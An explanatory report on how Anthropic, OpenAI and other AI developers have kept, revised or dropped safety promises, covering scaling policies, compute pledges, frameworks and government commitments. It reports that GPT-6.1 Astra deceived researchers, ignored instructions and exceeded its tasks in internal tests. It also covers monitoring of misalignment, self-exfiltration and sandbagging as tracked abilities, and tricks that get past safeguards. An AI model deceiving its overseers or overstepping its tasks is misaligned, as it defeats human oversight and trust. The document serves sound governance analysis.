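Version 2.2 explains how Anthropic arrived at the number behind the surviving AI research threshold. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. It roughly estimated that from 2018 to 2024, computing power grew 4.2 times a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and refinements after training added a factor of 3, for combined growth of about 35 times a year. A model that compressed two years of such progress into one would produce growth of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

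Anthropic's models were much closer to the lower threshold, that of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause. The policy required only level 3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals, and Anthropic had just voluntarily published a similar report. Still, the rewrite removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were about to reach.

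It also removed its references to cyberattacks. Version 2.2 had listed these as a danger to investigate and suggested "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models that were good at them. Six weeks after deleting that passage, Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview. Its conduct on hacking was therefore stricter than its new policy, which gives some support to the view that the written rules matter less than the people in charge.

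Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place, as Williams and Freund stress, and it promised to maintain level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever competitors do. It also added a useful check by requiring both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, to approve the Risk Report if the argument that others are worse plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Outside review is required only for reports that cover a highly capable model and have important passages redacted.

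### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic amended the new policy at least four times by July. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the details:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) redefined the AI research threshold and made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief it regularly.
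- Version 3.3 (26 May) redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model now crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom it would otherwise have to recruit.
- Version 3.4 (8 July) redefined the AI research threshold again. It also guaranteed the fully unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance could read it, and required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version.

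Most of this is administrative, and version 3.2 is an improvement. The remaining promises to delay depend on the AI research threshold, so it deserves a closer look.

Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of progress compared with what people would have achieved without it. Version 3.4 added that the pace must also be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

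Suppose that effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, that a chip shortage would have cut this to threefold, and that AI tools kept it at ninefold. Ninefold growth equals two years of threefold growth, so under version 3.1 the pace would arguably have doubled. Under version 3.4 it would not have, because doubling the earlier ninefold pace would require 81-fold growth a year. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect runaway self-improvement, and progress in this example is only continuing at its usual speed. That is a fair reading of the threshold's original purpose, but AI would be doing much of the research in this example, and that is when a company might lose track of what its systems are doing.

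### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to the world depends on every developer. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added three reasons drawn from experience. First, the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and better models were available before the trial ended. Second, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models crossed the thresholds, but the American government had turned towards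 competitiveness instead. Third, a company might not be able to reach the highest levels of security alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged its own top standard, SL5, "currently not possible".

The RAND example is weaker than it looks. For a model that doubled the pace of progress, version 2.2 required at least level 4 security, which Williams and Freund equate with RAND's SL4, one step below SL5. Anthropic had said only that it expected it might need more than this minimum. The point about ambiguity is much stronger, because if nobody can make the measurement that would trigger a pause, the decision to pause will always depend on judgement.

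Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers huge burdens or a pause, the company has a reason to find that it hasn't. He argued that removing the penalty should make the company's risk assessments more honest. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky also considers binding commitments in general a mistake, because companies know too little in advance to choose them well. He also reports that Karnofsky would not have Anthropic slow down merely because it couldn't prevent the theft of its weights, even at the higher AI research threshold.

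The incentive problem is real, but Anthropic could instead have solved it by keeping the penalty and letting someone else decide whether a model had crossed the red line.

### Was it a broken promise?

The old policy always allowed amendments with the board's approval and after consulting the Trust. Anthropic also announced the change publicly and explained it at length. On that basis, it amended the promise rather than breached it.

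The critics base their case on what Anthropic led people to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like a sailor tied to a mast. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. When the critic doubted the pause, Hubinger scolded them for not having read the policy. Mowshowitz argues that people decided whether to support Anthropic or work there partly on this understanding, and that Anthropic benefited. Hubinger says in his defence that he had claimed only that the policy stated clear lines, not that the lines would never change.

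Neither critic wanted Anthropic to keep the rule just because it had promised to. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to withdraw it, but he wanted the company held to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting the truth before it reached the point where it would have broken its word. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop.

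Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect, but Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so the public had hours of notice at most. Version 3.0 allows same-day publication. On the same day, Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally, and Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use. Nobody has shown that Mythos would have triggered a pause under the old rules, but employees and outsiders had no chance to object to the new rules before Anthropic began using a much more powerful model under them.

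The promise counts as "dropped". Anthropic still has commitments to delay, but they depend on how far ahead and how careful its competitors are. The old limit depended on whether Anthropic's own safeguards were good enough, and it was never really tested at the higher levels. Based on the critics' evidence, "broken promise" is a reasonable description in ordinary speech, even though Anthropic followed most of its own procedure.

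Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, had mixed views of the change. They disliked it at first because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and because a pause would have warned the world in a way that no report can. But they came to prefer dropping the promise openly to the alternatives, which were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the promise and use the footnote to escape it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

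They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own work, and that it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals. They warned that other companies might cite its example to weaken their frameworks without adding any of the new reporting. They also argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

### Could a pause by one company make the world less safe?

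Whether a pause by Anthropic would reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on how its competitors respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's next model adds a 1% chance of catastrophe and its competitors' models add 4%. If Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from 5% to 4%. But competitors may be careful partly because Anthropic is competing with them. If their share rose to 4.5% without that competition, the pause would still reduce the total risk, but if it rose to 6%, the pause would increase it.

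The argument therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic makes other companies by being at the frontier. There is some evidence that it does make them safer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some developers copied its filters for biological weapons. But a company at the frontier also pushes its competitors to move faster. Mowshowitz considered Claude clearly at the frontier by early 2026, despite earlier assurances to him and others that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. The argument is strongest for a company slightly behind reckless competitors and weakest for the leader.

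The length of the pause also matters. A two-year pause would probably end Anthropic's position as a leading developer. A one-month pause would not, and it would still show governments and competitors that someone with inside knowledge was worried.

A more general difficulty is that every developer can make the same argument about every other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the result in July. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone stopped. The usual remedy is an agreement that each side can check. Anthropic has proposed something like this, modelled loosely on missile treaties, under which all the leading companies would prove that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI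 could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down and suspected that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

By September Amodei was calling directly for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agreed with Amodei's diagnosis but objected to letting the industry regulate its own speed, especially on the advice of a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

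Amodei's essay is consistent with version 3.0, which also preferred joint action to acting alone. But the old promise to pause was a rule for ensuring that safety work could keep up, and Anthropic had deleted it seven months before the essay.

### METR's review of the risk claims

Without the pause, Anthropic has to rely heavily on its Risk Reports to show that it is being careful. In one of them, Anthropic claimed that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals was low as of July 2026. METR, the evaluation nonprofit, published its assessment on 20 October as *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

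METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models' values. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

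The review is good evidence for the new system of transparency, because an outsider with access found a weakness that ordinary readers could not have found, and could publish its criticism. But the review is bad news about the safeguards. Anthropic's own policy allows the case for safety to rest on a model's limits at first, but requires other support as models improve and that argument weakens. METR did not think the other support was ready. A gap of that kind was supposed to stop the next model under the first version of the policy, but under version 3.4 Anthropic is to describe it in its next report.

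### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research continued.

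Anthropic will pause general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable. The wait addresses a danger that release rules don't cover, because a company can use a model to build its successor long before any customer sees it.

The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage. One reader pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

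The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is compatible with the six-week figure, which is the time Anthropic may lose against its competitors. Dangerous capabilities would be postponed so little because other companies keep training and Anthropic's own researchers keep experimenting. The main benefit, if there is one, will be a better-protected and better-behaved model.

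Version 3.4 doesn't seem to have required the delay, and Amodei presented it as voluntary. Yet the decision closely resembles what the old policy was meant to produce, since Anthropic judged that its safeguards weren't good enough for the next model and held the model back. It did this alone, nine months after arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe, though a six-week delay is short enough to fit that argument.

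The delay is therefore evidence about Anthropic's present leadership. It counts against the view, common among critics in the spring, that the company would never let safety interfere with its plans. In April Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, but it is debatable whether six weeks is long enough.

It also suggests that the written promise did less to slow Anthropic than its supporters had hoped. The promise led to no known pause in 29 months, and Anthropic slowed down only after withdrawing it. The promise did work as a deadline. Anthropic says it built its level 3 filters to comply, and a company with no fixed requirement might have put that off.

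When a delay is voluntary, a competitor deciding whether to slow down can't know whether Anthropic will wait next time, and neither can a government deciding whether it needs a law. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this complaint to Fortune (2026) in September about earlier temporary slowdowns, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions. Amodei seems to accept the point, since the laws he proposed alongside the delay include outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

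January will be a better test of Anthropic's promise to pause than November was. Anthropic chose to stop when it suited the company, with a restart date already in view. If its security and alignment work is unfinished on that date and a competitor has just released a better model, Anthropic will have much more to lose by waiting longer.

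## OpenAI's promises on safety research and safeguards

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power for research on controlling AI much smarter than people. In December it published its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which set out when it would hold back a model or stop developing it. OpenAI has since widened the purpose of the computing promise and rewritten the framework.

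### Twenty percent of what?

The July promise came with a new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and admitted it had no way to control such a system. Developers correct their models by having people judge the answers, which stops working when people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. The team planned to build an AI that could do safety research about as well as a person, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work.

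OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* dedicated "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The sentence left three things unclear:

- **The total.** OpenAI promised a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, not of what it would have later. "Secured" might include chips it had ordered but not yet received.
- **The timing.** The team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year, a person familiar with its work told Fortune.
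- **The recipient.** OpenAI called the team its main bet but also expected "many teams to contribute".

An example with invented numbers shows how much the first two matter. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chip-years of computing by July 2023. A fifth of that is 20,000 chip-years, or 5,000 a year for four years. If OpenAI ran a million chips in 2027, the team's share that year would be 0.5%.

### What the team received

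Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work said it never got close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI divided its computing among teams every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The team of about 25 people did publish research on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

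Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal, and the team lost him, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, OpenAI probably never budgeted for the promise.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

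OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research division. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* partly defends the move, while granting that critics had good reason for doubt. Safety researchers who work beside the people building a model may well have more influence on it than a separate group. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also argued for closely testing the models under development. These are decent reasons to organise safety research differently, but they don't explain why OpenAI refused the team's requests while the team existed.

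### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions. On the day Fortune published its article, OpenAI (2024) said in a safety update that its safety work "has always happened across OpenAI".

That summer, a group of US senators asked in their *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) whether the company would still dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to safety research. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the commitment and that it had always meant safety work throughout the company. Altman also promised at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company" in a 1 August post that NDTV reproduced.

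OpenAI is right that it never reserved all the computing for one team. But it had promised the computing for research on superintelligence, which its announcement described as additional to existing work on making products like ChatGPT safer. If ordinary product safety work counts, OpenAI could meet the 2024 version of the promise without doing any research on superintelligence.

The 20% promise therefore counts as "revised". The reports come close to showing a breach, but the four years run until July 2027 and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing power its other teams have used. The reports do show that the promise had little influence on how OpenAI allocated its chips in the first ten months.

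### The thresholds of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was more precise. It covered four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would rate each model Low, Medium, High or Critical for each risk, before and after adding safeguards.

For weapons, a model counted as High if it gave meaningful help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. It counted as Critical if it could help anyone at all make a known weapon, or help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

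| Rating | Rule of December 2023 | Rule of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or below | OpenAI may release the model | OpenAI abolished these ratings |
| High | No release until safeguards bring the rating down to Medium | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Critical | No further development, except to improve safety, until safeguards bring the rating down to High | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that are good enough for this level |

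Both versions also require tighter security for High models. OpenAI's management appoints a Safety Advisory Group to review the test results, but the group can't block a decision. The chief executive, or someone they name, decides whether to release a model, and the board can reverse that decision.

### What changed in April 2025

The most important change in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was to the test for releasing a model rated High. Under the first version, OpenAI repeated its tests with the safeguards switched on and checked whether the rating fell. It came to consider this method flawed because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will score low even if a simple trick would get it to help. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard and then judges whether enough risk remains to matter. This method is more sensible, but outsiders will find it harder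 to dispute the result.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the revision, reached a similar view. It praised the new version for being better organised and for its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that the framework "isn’t much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

OpenAI also added a clause about competitors. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that risk. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are stronger.

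Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, wrote in a LinkedIn message that the company was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone", Fortune (2025) reported. That is too harsh, since OpenAI must disclose when it uses the clause and must keep its safeguards stronger than its competitor's. However, if the competitor has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would meet that second requirement. The main protection is therefore the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

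OpenAI is not known to have used the competitor clause, so it is untested. But even without the clause, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause's conditions, including the public announcement, don't apply to this ordinary assessment.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. In 2023 it had said it would rate a model High if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2025 it decided persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would deal with misuse through its product rules and investigations.

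This makes sense for political advertising, but not for a Critical model. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique published on LessWrong, argued that society could not cope with such a model even with warning. Persuasion also affects whether OpenAI can control its own systems. One sample test in the 2023 framework was whether a model could persuade employees to copy its weights to a new location.

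Several smaller changes went in different directions:

- OpenAI had promised independent audits of its test results. It now promises outside testing if it thinks a release warrants this and if testers are "available".
- It dropped its plan for safety drills at least once a year.
- A model that could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems used to count as Critical. OpenAI now only studies this ability, along with others such as deliberately doing badly on tests, and none of them triggers a halt.
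- It made the Critical level for hacking easier to reach. A model used to qualify if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in all software projects, and now "many hardened real-world critical systems" are enough.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework appears to be still in force. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the European Union, but said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* partly brings back persuasion by including risk levels for "harmful manipulation". In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but on 1 September it was still applying the 2025 thresholds.

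### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first faced the rule for Critical models in August 2026. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High for hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. It also paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet the new security rules. OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

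The framework called for halting development, not slowing it. OpenAI's best defence is that saying it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical is not the same as finding that it was. Anthropic's policy before 2026 required the company to treat a model it couldn't clear as having crossed the threshold, but OpenAI's framework has no such rule. OpenAI made the formal finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which also described the safeguards a Critical model needs. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra later that month.

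On this reading, OpenAI did not breach the framework, but the halt never took effect because OpenAI had already met the condition for lifting it by the time the rule applied.

In 2025 OpenAI had also not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. It expected to update the framework before it had such a model, but it did not do so in time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way. OpenAI therefore decided what safeguards a Critical model needed in the same few weeks that it was preparing one for release.

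Still, the release rule counts as "kept under test", because OpenAI held Astra back while it built stronger safeguards. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Under Altman's 2024 wording, OpenAI could perhaps count this towards its promised 20% for safety, although the computing is mostly used for operations, not research. The framework as a whole counts as "revised", and its limits on persuasion as "dropped".

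### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, and such behaviour is most dangerous when a model works that way. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI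 model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The written framework probably didn't require this decision. Its thresholds measure a model's capabilities, and none of them covers deception. Once a model is High or Critical for another risk, OpenAI must show that it has enough protection against the model acting on its own. It can show this through the model's good behaviour, monitoring that catches harmful actions, or limits on what the model can access. Managers could have argued that the monitoring they had just built for GPT-6 Astra was enough for its successor too.

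OpenAI has not published a rule for how much deception is too much. The available evidence therefore suggests that managers chose to shelve the model, and that the framework gave them good reasons to do so but did not require it. The decision is to their credit, and it is better evidence about OpenAI's leadership in September 2026 than about the framework.

The decision was a limited setback for OpenAI. It already had a strong product in GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than a month. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, about a month after the planned release of the shelved version. OpenAI said that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

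### Who can check

A promise about a release is easier to check because the release is public. Anyone could see that OpenAI had not launched GPT-6.1 Astra in October. When OpenAI launches a model, it publishes test results, and outsiders can try to get past the safeguards themselves. They can't see whether OpenAI tested the model honestly or left out bad results, but they know to start asking when the model launches.

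Only the company knows how many chips it has and who is using them, so outsiders can't see when it fails to give a team its share. It can also describe the same work as safety research or product development. Training a model to follow instructions better, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Because the pledge ran until July 2027, OpenAI could answer any earlier complaint by saying that most of the computing would come later. It would have been easier to hold OpenAI to a fixed number of chip-hours per quarter for a named purpose, with an auditor to count them.

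The public learned about the refused requests only because current and former employees spoke anonymously. Some feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of people who criticised it. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

The 2025 framework lets employees report suspected violations, which OpenAI promises to investigate, and ask for summaries of test results. Outside evaluators depend on OpenAI for access and on its staff to explain what they are looking at.

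In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with the evaluator METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

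Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company that builds models capable of serious hacking has to control what its staff disclose, even to people it trusts. But the three researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety, which could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them. An employee who notices a problem in a test now has to guess how much they can safely tell an evaluator. OpenAI could reduce that doubt by publishing its rules for staff who talk to evaluators.

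## The joint pledges to governments of 2023 and 2024

AI developers have also made joint promises to governments that asked for them. In July 2023, seven companies accepted eight commitments at the White House. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed another set at a summit in Seoul, including a red line against building models whose risks they could not contain. Because many companies signed the same text, outsiders could compare what each did next. Some did most of what they had promised, while a few published nothing after signing.

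### The White House commitments

The table lists the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), with the signatories' average score on each from Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The scores are based on evidence that companies had published by the end of 2024.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
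|---|---|---|
| Testing | To look for dangerous abilities in major new models, with help from outside experts | 35% |
| Information sharing | To exchange information on risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Weight security | To protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | 23% |
| Outside reports | To reward people who find and report flaws | 34% |
| Labelling | To help people recognise AI-generated sound and pictures | 92% |
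| Public reporting | To publish a report on each significant new model's abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Social risks | To research risks such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Public benefit | To build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

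Hardly any of these pledges are red lines. The companies mostly promised to do more of something without setting a minimum, so even a small effort could count as keeping the promise.

The promises about particular models were also limited in scope. In the July version they applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier, so they covered nothing already on sale. The wording leaves unclear whether the frontier stays where it was in July 2023. If it does, the promises cover nearly every later flagship model, but if it moves, a company can release a model slightly weaker than the market leader without having to publish a report. For the September signatories, the White House changed the test to models stronger than the company's own best. Under the July wording, a company like Adobe might never have built a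 model that counted.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments. Now that California and the European Union have laws on some of the same issues, a company could argue that some of its commitments have expired.

A year after the companies made their White House commitments, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. The clearest gap was in testing. The companies had promised to give "significant attention" to whether models could copy themselves, but Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking,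 which could be a precursor. That test is reasonable but doesn't fulfill Meta's promise.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the White House text. Two of them independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what each company had published about itself. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

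The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had only about five months to publish something, came last with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September signatories 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the gap arose because the commitments suited the first group's business better.

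Weight security was the weakest area. The paper's abstract gives the average score as 17%, while its results table gives 23%. The difference comes from Palantir. The table gives it full marks by default because it doesn't build frontier models, but the introduction lists it among the companies that scored zero. Either way, most signatories had published nothing that satisfied any of the three indicators.

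One of those indicators shows how the scoring worked. The companies had promised to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it", and the scorers looked for a published document that showed this:

- Google passed because it described access controls that let in only the staff who needed access for business purposes.
- OpenAI passed because it described an internal service that manages access to sensitive resources, including weights.
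- Cohere failed. It limited its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who needed them, but the scorers did not consider this the same as limiting access to weights.
- Anthropic failed because its Responsible Scaling Policy discussed access management without specifically mentioning access to weights.

On a neighbouring indicator, cybersecurity for weights, Anthropic passed and Google failed. Anthropic had described controls that require two people to approve an action, while Google had published nothing about protecting the weights of its Gemini models. These scores mainly measure what each company chose to write down, so they don't establish that Google restricts access more tightly than Anthropic.

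Scores based on disclosure can be too low, because only the public reporting commitment obliged companies to publish anything, and a company that explains exactly how it guards its weights may help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points but answer that a company that makes a public promise should let the public check it, and that most companies could reveal more without weakening their security.

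The scores can also be too high. The labelling average is 92% largely because companies whose models produce no sound or pictures got full marks by default. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child abuse material. The study excluded press reports, so accounts of OpenAI rushing its GPT-4o tests and refusing computing power to its Superalignment team could not lower OpenAI's score. All 16 companies passed the indicator on reporting what their models can do, though they would have reported this anyway to sell the models.

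Sources disagreed even on a simple fact. Transformer reported in 2024 that OpenAI's bug bounty programme excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for including them, citing an OpenAI page from 2023. Their study is therefore good evidence that the companies differed greatly in how much they could show they had done, but weaker evidence of what they did.

### The red line agreed in Seoul

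Between the White House and Seoul pledges, companies made a narrower one at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. They agreed to let governments help test their next models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute access for this testing.

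The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. Each company that signed promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the UK government, the framework would set the threshold at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. A company that could not keep the risks below that threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

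This promise was a broad red line, but each company decided where to draw it. A company could set the threshold so high that no foreseeable model would reach it, or describe it so vaguely that nobody could tell whether a model had. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from the time, called the promise about the best one could expect short of all the companies adopting a specific policy. It also complained that people paid almost no attention to what such policies contained or whether companies followed them.

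MLex (2025) reported that four more companies signed just before the Paris summit. The table sorts all twenty companies using the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| | The sixteen signatories of May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
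| Published none | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Naver had frameworks well before the deadline. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last week or so before it. xAI had only a draft, which applied to unspecified future models. The company promised a final version within three months, missed that date as well, and published one in August 2025.

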